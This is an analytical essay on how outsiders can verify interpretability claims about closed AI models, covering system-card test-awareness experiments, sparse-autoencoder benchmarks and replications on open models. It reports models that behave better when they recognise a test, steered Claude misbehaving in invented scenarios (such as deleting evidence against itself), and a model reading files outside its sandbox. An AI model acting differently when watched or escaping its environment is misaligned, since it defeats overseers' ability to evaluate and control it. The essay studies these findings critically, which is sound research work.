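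## Proprietary models that outsiders cannot examine

Publication terms like Apollo's matter because readers usually can't check a report on a proprietary model themselves. How much they can check depends on what the company has released and what kind of claim it is making.

| What outsiders have | Existence claim about the company's model | Method claim | Usefulness claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper only | They can look for errors and gaps | They can rebuild the method from its description and try it on open-weight models | They can see whether the company used a fair baseline |
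| The method's code | No better than with the paper | They can run the company's own version on open-weight models | They can run the comparison on open-weight models |
| Code and trained tools for other models | No better than with the paper | The same test, without the cost of training the tools | The same comparison, at less cost |
| Queries to the finished model | They can check the behaviour the claim predicts, but not its internal cause | They can check only predictions about behaviour | They can measure how well text-only baselines do |
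| Activations of the original model | They can repeat the measurement, and the steering too if they may change activations | They can try the method on cases they choose | They can run the full comparison |
| Its weights and training data | They can also study how the phenomenon arose in training | They can also plant a known flaw and see whether the method finds it | They can include baselines that retrain the model |

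The rows do not follow a strict order, since anyone can pay to query Claude even when Anthropic has released no code. No row is enough to settle an outlook claim, because such a claim depends on results from many models and on what counts as success.

A paper alone can be enough to test a method. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. According to Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, he reproduced at least three quarters of a paper's claims in 63.5 percent of cases. When the original authors helped, the figure rose to 85 percent. Clear writing predicted success better than anything else.

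Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that companies have a good scientific reason to withhold code. Either the paper contains enough detail for competitors to rebuild the work, in which case secrecy delays them only a little, or it doesn't, and the paper has little scientific value. This is a fair objection when a company describes a new method, but it is weaker for a finding about Claude, because outsiders have no copy of Claude on which to repeat the experiment, even if the paper describes it perfectly.

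### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Companies publish a system card, a long document describing safety tests, with each major model. Since 2025 some of Anthropic's cards have included interpretability results, which readers may use to judge whether a model is safe. The most detailed example is in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025.

The researchers were worried about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Claude rarely did anything harmful in a test after saying that it was being tested. The researchers could have excluded those transcripts, but the rest could still have included tests that Claude recognised without saying so.

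They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training, then used the SAE to compare an early snapshot with the finished model. On tests for misbehaviour, the ten features whose activation had grown most included several related to fake or fictional content.

The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent test awareness. Four were features from the first step, and six were features they had found by less systematic searches. The last four directions came from pairs of short texts. They computed one by subtracting the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario".

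The experiment used 100 invented scenarios in which Claude could benefit from acting badly, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude called the scenario a test more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 directions made it mention a test less often. It also made Claude misbehave in some cases, usually in 5 percent of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8 or 9 percent. Steering against ten random SAE features produced no misbehaviour.

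The team adjusted the steering strength by hand to get large effects without garbled text, and it didn't report how many strengths it tried. This selection is not the main weakness of the result. Even if the team tried ten strengths for each direction, and any strong push made Claude misbehave in 1 percent of scenarios, the chance that at least one of those 140 attempts would reach 8 percent is only about one in a thousand. However, the random features matched the strength of the SAE features only, so they are a less exact control for the directions built from pairs of texts.

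It is harder to establish what the steering changed inside Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that a direction might combine test awareness with something like ethical caution, although nothing in the feature labels or the texts suggested it. Making a model less alert to "fake or suspicious content" might also make it more gullible, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot, the features were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing good conduct from bad when Claude had not mentioned a test.

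The effect also varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, or one to a few cases. On a test about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero.

Anthropic published the feature labels, the texts used to build directions, the main results and excerpts from several transcripts, but not the sparse autoencoder, the snapshots or the activations. An outsider could build the same four text-based directions in an open-weight model but couldn't repeat any of the steering on Claude. One relevant outside result came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the ability may have been there early in this stage of training, and that what grew was the prominence of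 that recognition in the model's processing.

The existence claim deserves only a modest discount because Anthropic reported a random control and weak results, and the finding cast doubt on its own safety tests. I would discount its comparison between models more. Anthropic found that even under the strongest steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of the 100 scenarios. That is reassuring about real use only if the steering removed most of the test awareness, which nobody outside the company could check. Anthropic also recommended making such internal audits a standard part of safety testing. To support this usefulness claim, it would need to show that the audits reveal more than, say, rewriting the scenarios to look more realistic.

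### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic repeated the steering tests on Claude Opus 4.6, and its card for that model also has a section on estimating unspoken awareness. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reported modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. It added that the model's suspicion that it is being tested might be part of how it recognises misuse. In that case, steering would remove a safeguard that also works in real use, and the experiment would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Thezvi thought this should not be hard to test, but only someone who can steer the model could run the test.

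Later cards include estimates of how often models are aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises the figures for Claude Mythos Preview. In 6.5 percent of the model's turns in the main behavioural tests, the activations suggested awareness but the text did not. In 0.8 percent only the text did, and in 0.3 percent both did. Another 9.4 percent were unclear. So when Claude said it was in a test, the activation-based method clearly agreed only about a quarter of the time. If the method also misses most unspoken awareness, the true share could be several times 6.5 percent, unless many of the cases it flagged were false alarms. Outsiders would need the activations to check this.

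For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect test awareness to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Mythos 5.2's system card offers less on this point than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which at least reported rates of misbehaviour with and without steering.

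The missing estimate matters because, as Karvonen and colleagues found, activation-reading tools almost never show that a concept caused a behaviour. A judge could easily see test awareness alongside a choice and infer that the awareness caused the choice. Since Anthropic scored the older models too, the 43 percent figure is reasonable evidence that signs of awareness have become more common, but it is much weaker evidence that awareness changed the model's behaviour in 43 percent of cases.

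Two other 2026 cards also mention interpretability findings in their opening summaries. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, it is aware that they are transgressive. This second claim is important but hard to evaluate, because a feature that is active when a model reads about broken rules may also be active when it breaks one, which isn't quite the same as the model knowing that it is doing wrong.

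Careful readers can still find problems from the text alone. Cheema did so with Mythos 5.2, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Both critiques were possible without looking inside a model, but they could not establish how much the problems had changed the results.

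### When outsiders have to use a different model

Outsiders can't examine Claude's internals, so they usually try to repeat a finding on an open-weight model. Suppose a true claim about a frontier model replicates on a weaker open model half the time, and a false one does so 10 percent of the time. A successful replication multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, while a failure divides them by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. A reader who was 20 percent confident in the claim would rise to 56 percent after a success but fall only to 12 percent after a failure.

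A failure is weaker evidence because it has two likely explanations. The claim may be false, or the open model may lack something that Claude has. The table shows how the numbers change under other assumptions.

| Situation | Replicates if the claim is true | Replicates if it is false | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure divides them by | 20% confidence becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker open model | 50% | 10% | 5 | 1.8 | 56% or 12% |
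| Open model close to the original | 80% | 10% | 8 | 4.5 | 67% or 5% |
| Phenomenon found mainly in the largest models | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.06 | 27% or 19% |
| Method that often gives the same misleading result everywhere | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 1.2 | 24% or 17% |
| Claim about one named model | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 1.07 | 23% or 19% |
| The original model itself | 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 | 69% or 3% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values. If false claims replicate 10 percent of the time, a failed replication divides the odds that a claim is true by 5 only if true claims replicate 82 percent of the time. A company whose finding fails to replicate on an open model can nearly always answer that the model was too weak, and it will sometimes be right.

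Trying more open models may add little evidence, because they may all fail for the same reason. Two independent failures would divide the odds by 3.2 in the first case, but if both models are too small, the second failure adds almost nothing. Testing a range of sizes is more informative. If an effect is absent in a small model, faint in a medium one and clear in a large one, a reader has some reason to expect it in Claude.

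A successful replication can also prove little if the method is misleading. If a way of labelling features makes noise look meaningful, it will do so in Llama as well as in Claude, and both teams will report the same false finding. Outsiders can make a false claim much less likely to replicate by building their own controls, such as comparisons with random directions.

Replicating a finding on another model is least useful when the claim is about one named model, as most system card findings are. When Anthropic repeated its test-awareness experiment on an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering increased misbehaviour much more than it did in the finished model. If the size of the effect changes that much within a single training run, an experiment on Llama can't establish how large it is in Claude.

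Even the direction of the effect may differ between companies. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers compared how six of their models handled warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the models mentioned being tested far more often there. Their beliefs about what the test measured seemed to matter more. The models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, and 22.8 percent when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers cautioned that their tests and real sessions matched only roughly. The study also used private usage logs, so outsiders can't repeat it either, even though it involved no activations.

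Open models are still the right place to test the general method. An outsider could build Anthropic's text-based directions in several of them, steer each model with those directions, and compare the results with those from random directions. Success would make it more plausible that the method works on Claude, but it wouldn't show how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

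### Reasons for keeping a model closed

Companies have good reasons not to publish their models' weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and the company can't get them back. These reasons don't apply to letting outsiders run experiments on the company's own computers.

Companies also have a broader, commercial reason to restrict outside access. Anthropic already worries about illicit distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's outputs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Activations in bulk would probably help a copier more than text does. A company could reduce that risk by limiting the number of requests or by returning only summary results, such as how often a feature was active.

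Misuse is the strongest reason to restrict steering. Anthropic's experiment made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more willing to follow harmful instructions, and an outsider with the same controls could do that on purpose. But companies can vet interpretability researchers before giving them access. Anthropic already does something similar when it gives selected organisations access to Mythos, which has weaker safeguards for biology and cybersecurity than the public version of the same model.

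A company may also want to keep its test scenarios private so that later models don't encounter them in training. Outsiders can write their own scenarios instead, which is a better check.

### Ways to let outsiders check

The easiest remedy is for companies to publish more of their experimental records. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that researchers who can't release code should give reviewers their experiment logs, their result files and the code that calculates the reported scores. Five experienced reviewers took about five minutes to check a short example and up to an hour for a longer one. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, Anthropic could release the outcome of every scenario for every direction and steering strength it tried. This would show how much selection took place while keeping the model private. Reviewers would still have to trust that the files were genuine.

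Companies can share advance drafts with people who have a reason to find faults in their claims. Anthropic's July 2026 post on Claude's "workspace" appeared with outside commentaries, including one by Nanda, who works for a rival. Rivals could also test a finding on their own proprietary frontier models, which are closer to Claude than most open models are. They still can't examine Claude itself, and the company has to be willing to show a competitor its work early. Sharing a draft raises few security or misuse concerns because it doesn't expose weights or steering controls.

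Invited evaluators get more access to a model than other outsiders do, but they can't necessarily read its activations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions that METR, a non-profit group that measures AI capabilities, and Frontier Design tested that model before release. Both groups and AISI also tested Mythos 5.2. METR studied Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and another partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Both are findings about behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also notes that the company ran most of the evaluations itself.

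Evaluators may not see the model that customers get, either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that METR tested an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version may be useful for judging a dangerous ability, since it gives a more cautious estimate. But testing a different version would be a serious limitation for a finding about test awareness, given how differently two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to steering.

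The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 could solve more of the problem, because people working inside a company can use its computers without taking anything out of the company. It is unclear whether those evaluators will be able to read activations. The "employee-like access" Altman described may not include this, since most employees probably don't need to read activations. Among OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire is the most likely to see them, because it specialises in interpretability, but it doesn't plan to publish everything it finds.

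To check a result like the one in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, an evaluator would need access to the finished model and the earlier snapshot, permission to steer both, and freedom to choose the scenarios and steering directions. The evaluator would also need the right to publish the outcome if the result didn't hold up. Otherwise, mainly the company would learn from the check, and readers would still see only the results it chose to release.

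Remote access could open the same experiment to more people. A vetted researcher would send in, say, 200 new scenarios and the texts for building a direction. The company would run them on Claude and return the replies, along with those from random directions at the same strength. If the original finding is right, the best direction should produce misbehaviour in about 16 of the 200 scenarios, or 8 percent, and the random ones in almost none. The weights would never leave the company, and the researcher wouldn't receive raw activations that could help someone copy the model. Vetting researchers and limiting what they may ask would reduce the risk of misuse, though each new user would still be a possible security problem.

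A company wouldn't have to open every finding in this way. Grossman's apple seller stays honest just because someone could count the apples. If outsiders could pick a few findings from each system card and try to reproduce them on the same model, the company would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

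## Released sparse autoencoders and other open tools

Outsiders can't yet rerun a system card's experiments on Claude, so most outside checks of interpretability use tools that companies and universities have released for open-weight models. Since early 2025, several groups have used these tools to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods, and the SAEs have usually done worse.

### Who released what

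| Release | From | Date | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SAEs | OpenAI | 2024 | GPT-2 small |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | August 2024 | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters |
| Llama Scope | A group at Fudan University and elsewhere | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Goodfire's SAEs | Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Circuit-tracing library | Anthropic, through its fellowship programme | May 2025 | At first Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B |
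| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Jacobian lens code | Anthropic | July 2026 | Open-weight models, with a lens fitted to each |

The licences are rarely an obstacle. Google lets anyone reuse Gemma Scope, even commercially, if they give credit, and Anthropic's circuit-tracing library has the permissive MIT licence. The choice of models is more limiting. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had trained an SAE on GPT-4, but the SAEs it released with that work were for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

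Many people use these tools through Neuronpedia, a website where they can look up a feature, read the texts that activate it and see a label written by a language model. The site also offers the Jacobian lens, which lists words associated with a model's internal state and is the technique behind Anthropic's July 2026 post on Claude's "workspace". For example, when a Qwen model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the top word is "spiders". Neuronpedia provides ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and asks volunteers to contribute more.

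### Checking a single feature

In a 2025 study of SAE probes with largely negative results, Kantamneni and colleagues examined a Gemma Scope feature labeled "mentions of living rooms". The feature scored 0.99 at picking out English sentences that contained the phrase, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. It apparently detects the English words rather than the idea of a living room, which a reader could not have learned from a list of its strongest English examples.

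The same team found a feature that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly (0.989) but had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Researchers usually grade such labels automatically, much as Anthropic did for its 100 random features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a version in which a language model uses the label to predict whether the feature will be active on new passages, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

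Such a score depends on which passages the test includes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first papers on the method, recomputed its scores using randomly chosen text instead of a mixture that included the strongest examples. The scores dropped significantly, although SAE features still beat the alternatives. Anyone with a released SAE can repeat this check by sampling a feature's weak activations as well as its strong ones.

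An outsider can test whether a feature depends on chance by training another SAE on the same activations from a different random starting point, or seed, but this takes more computing. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for Llama 3 8B. With about 131,000 features in each SAE, only 30 percent appeared under different seeds. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful breakdown of activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

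Small SAEs can be much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that five SAEs with 15 features each matched on 93.3 percent of their features. But the SAEs that companies showcase have thousands or millions of features. Anthropic's steering result stands even if the bridge feature doesn't reappear under another seed, because steering that particular feature changed Claude's answers. Instability across seeds is a much bigger problem for claims about how many concepts a model contains or which ones it lacks.

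### Probing on 113 datasets

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that probes built from SAE features slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to that dataset, so they tested the general claim on 113 others. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one statement follows from another. The team ran its main experiments on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

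For each task, the team built SAE probes from the 16 or 128 features that differed most between positive and negative examples, and compared them with five ordinary kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. With so many combinations, some SAE would look good on any given test by luck, so the team picked the best method for each dataset on one set of examples and measured its performance on another. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAEs offer something new, the second result should be better.

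With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected this, because an SAE discards some information, and had hoped SAEs would help in harder conditions. But SAEs gave no meaningful improvement when the team used as few as two training examples or classes as lopsided as 5 percent to 95. SAE probes also did no better than ordinary ones when the team flipped up to half of the training labels. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, SAE probes often did worse.

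The study also shows how weak baselines can make SAE probes look better. When every probe read only the last token of the text, SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets. On a random sample of 60 datasets, SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text beat the last-token baselines 19.6 percent of the time. That figure fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines also had a good way of combining tokens. Anthropic's baseline also used the whole text, but in a way that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly.

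At a win rate of 19.6 percent, a team that tests one randomly chosen dataset has about a one-in-five chance of finding an advantage for SAEs. If it tests five unrelated datasets, the chance of at least one win is about two in three. Anthropic's original result may well be correct for its dataset, but nobody outside the company knows whether that dataset was typical, so the result deserved a large discount as evidence that SAE probes are generally better.

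SAEs did better at exposing mistakes in the data. One feature was active on ungrammatical sentences, and its activity often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the official label about a quarter of the time. On those disputed sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels.

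The ordinary probe could also reveal the problem once the team knew to look for it. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that finding such flaws was considerably easier in practice with SAEs, because Neuronpedia already had the tools. It also suggests that the probe might miss a flaw that was only the second or third most relevant pattern in the data. SAEs might therefore reveal more flaws than probes in a fixed amount of time, but the study didn't test this.

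In the comments on *Takeaways*, one reader argued that even a perfect SAE might lose this kind of comparison. The team had used the same layer of the model for every task, the one where the baselines did best on average. If the model represents a concept cleanly only at some other layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weakly related signals, while an SAE probe is limited to a few features. Someone replied that this did favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. Since the code and the SAEs are public, anyone can test this by running the methods at several layers.

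Better SAE designs don't clearly fix the method's problems either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024 and found that newer ones performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### AxBench and the argument about steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods for detecting concepts in Gemma 2 models and for steering the models towards them. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope's SAE features, 500 for each of four layers (two in the 2B model and two in the 9B), so each concept supposedly had a matching feature. GPT-4o mini wrote texts with and without each concept, including hard cases that used a related word in a different sense.

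In the steering test, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, one each for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
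| LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not tested |

The simple baseline, the difference between average activations, failed in five of Templeton and colleagues' seven cases on Claude 3 Sonnet, where each average came from only one or two texts. Wu and colleagues used 72 texts for each average, and on average the baseline steered better than the SAE features at all four layers they tested.

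Poor labels explain most of the SAEs' weakness at detection. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the labelled examples instead of Neuronpedia's label, about 90 percent of the gap to the best method disappeared. They acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words and miss abstract concepts. But choosing features this way made steering slightly worse, so bad labels can't fully explain the SAEs' weakness at steering. The detection test may also be too easy, since counting words did about as well as the better-chosen SAE feature.

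Wu and colleagues had their own method, ReFT-r1, to promote, which is a reason to check how they treated the others. But they tuned each method separately and reported that prompting and fine-tuning steered better than ReFT-r1. The most serious replies to the paper are about how to choose the SAE feature.

A feature that is active on texts about baseball doesn't necessarily make a model write about baseball. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) therefore gives each feature an output score, which is higher if increasing the feature's activation makes the words associated with it more likely. Steering worked better after the researchers removed low-scoring features.

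In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for the SAE features that best matched each tag. When steered with these features, Gemma 2 9B scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA on several of the site's forums. The researchers had tuned their procedure on one layer and held out another, which makes it less likely that they simply fitted the procedure to the test.

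Their comparison still favors SAEs more than AxBench's did. The procedure keeps only the 50 best matches for each forum, so it shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever a user needs. The researchers also didn't run LoRA on the new, simpler topics. They used its score on AxBench's original concepts, and it might have improved on the new topics, as prompting did. Prompting still scored higher than the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

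*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the usual practice of taking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour misses some of the best ones for steering. It suggests also including features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for that behaviour.

A feature that steers a model well may still have a misleading label. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) examined features that researchers had used to protect models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Most of the effective features depended on a token's position in the text rather than on harmful intent. A company could therefore be right that steering with such a feature makes its model safer but wrong about why.

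### SAEs trained on models that have learned nothing

When an SAE finds readable features in a trained model, the model may not have learned them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on models with random parameters. Such a model can't do anything useful with language, so any readable features must come from the text itself or from the structure of the network.

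The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the parameters with random numbers of similar size, and in others they replaced all except the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens. They also made a control in which a token got a new random embedding each time it appeared. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model describe them and scored the descriptions automatically.

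In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Anthropic had run a similar check in 2023 on its one-layer model, where the scores did distinguish trained from random. A method may therefore pass a check on a tiny model but fail it on the larger models that matter.

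The features from random models were simpler, tending to be active on one or a few particular tokens, and this didn't change much from layer to layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. A feature that is active only on the word "bridge" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score whether or not the model has learned anything about bridges.

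Most critics accepted the result but disputed how much followed from it. Marks, Karvonen and others replied that it was valid but could be partly explained by how the team had generated and scored the descriptions, according to a commenter on *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* The title alludes to a brain scan that seemed to find activity in a dead salmon.

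*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes its own comparison of SAEs from trained and random models, using one Pythia model. *SAEBench* notes that its judge had to identify which passages activate a feature, whereas the judge used by Heap and colleagues mostly had to say whether the right tokens were marked. Heap and colleagues also found similar patterns when they asked about passages. On one *SAEBench* measure of targeted editing, the random model's SAEs scored better than the trained model's, although the benchmark was not designed to compare different models.

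Heap and colleagues criticize the use of the average score, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Anthropic also relied on the average score when it compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. That comparison is still evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons, but it is weak evidence that the features reflect what Claude learned. The steering and switching-off experiments are much better evidence of that.

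Checking whether an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained with other seeds may be a better test than scoring the features' descriptions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs trained on a random version of GPT-2 could also get high description scores, but their features did not reappear under other seeds. A company could report both results for an SAE it keeps private.

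*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained model but randomised part of the SAE instead. In some versions the feature directions stayed at or near random values, and in another the part that determines when a feature is active stayed random. On real activations, mostly from Gemma 2 2B, these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for readable features against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits.

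The comparison is a little less damning than it sounds. In the least restricted version, each direction could move until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). It could then have a similarity of up to 0.6 with some useful direction, whereas two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An SAE trained this way has learned a good deal. But a benchmark that barely separates it from a fully trained one is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features.

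The team's other experiment is harder to explain away because the researchers knew which features the SAEs should find. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 true features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation, but this experiment suggests that such a figure is a poor measure of how many of the model's concepts they found. The 7 to 9 percent recovery rate can't be assumed to hold for Claude, because its activations may differ from the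 artificial ones.

Some of these failures may come from the design of the standard SAE rather than the idea itself. A standard SAE gives each feature a single direction, but some concepts seem to need several. In the open model Mistral 7B, for instance, the months of the year form a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that a standard SAE breaks this ring into many separate features. Their version lets a feature span several directions, and one such feature preserves the whole ring in calendar order.

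It also reduced absorption, a fault in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates in its place, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Korznikov and colleagues found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without recovering the features, so this may be a good trade, but a practical test against ordinary probes would be more convincing.

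### What the released tools can't settle

The company that releases a tool still decides what outsiders can test. Google released SAEs for Gemma 2 27B, but Wu and colleagues could not find a public list of concept labels for them, so they stopped at the 9B model. No matching SAEs existed for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so they used ones trained on the model before its chat training. DeepMind had the same mismatch in its own probing test, and retraining the SAEs on chat data helped.

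A poor result may therefore reflect a poor SAE. Repeating the test with SAEs from someone else, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with Llama Scope, helps check this. The failures in probing now cover two families of models and several SAE designs, so one faulty release is unlikely to explain them. SAEs may still work better on much larger models. Neuronpedia reports that a volunteer's tool for describing the activations of a small Qwen model in words worked for simple concepts but not for planning in poetry. Either the tool was weak or the model doesn't plan its poems, and testing a small open model can't show which would be true of Claude.

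Convenience also shapes what researchers study. Kantamneni and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen, and Korznikov and colleagues all ran their main experiments on Gemma 2. If Gemma 2 models are unusual, they may all have made the same mistake. A student with a few weeks will also tend to test a method whose tools are ready to download. As a result, outside researchers have scrutinized SAEs far more than methods that companies describe but don't release, so the lack of published failures for those methods isn't evidence that they work better.

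Google in particular has made it easy for others to find flaws in its SAEs by releasing them as Gemma Scope. Much of the negative evidence concerns Gemma Scope because it was available, while nobody outside Anthropic could run the same tests on the SAEs for Claude. Concluding from this that Anthropic's SAEs are better would reward the company for keeping them private.

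## Independent replications of three company findings

Outside researchers have used open-weight models to test three of Anthropic's best-known findings: that Claude plans its rhymes, that it sometimes detects a concept researchers have injected into its activations, and that it has something like a global workspace. Part of each finding held up, usually the less striking part.

### Where a model settles on a rhyme

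Early activity alone doesn't show that the "rabbit" and "habit" features influenced Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme in the carrot couplet, so Anthropic's circuit-tracing team suppressed both features and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, one prompt token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline token between the two lines. In a separate test on 25 random poems, injecting a planned-word feature made Claude end its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

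The position of the intervention matters because a model could also rhyme without planning, by choosing the rhyming word only at the end of the line. Intervening just before the last word would change an unplanned rhyme as easily as a planned one, but intervening several words earlier should change the rhyme only if the model has already stored its choice there.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same pattern in four small open models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two versions of Qwen3. He combined them with cross-layer transcoders that other groups had released, and ran everything on one consumer graphics card. In all seven combinations the intervention worked at only one position, so the curve had a single spike, as Anthropic's did. Unlike Anthropic's, the spike was at the last token before the rhyme in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh.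 Intervening at the newline did not change the rhyme.

Random features also had their largest effect at the last token in most trials, though a far smaller one. An intervention there directly affects the next word, so the spike's position may be weak evidence of where a model makes its choice. The spike's size is more informative. The chosen features raised the injected word's probability to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, but in the five Qwen combinations it stayed below 0.01, too low to change what the model writes.

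These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the models nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second experiment in which the prompts stopped at the newline and the models wrote the whole line, 8,640 lines in total. Injecting a word at the newline strongly affected the beginning of the line but had almost no effect on the end. In one Gemma combination, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the injected word and keeps the poem's original rhyme.

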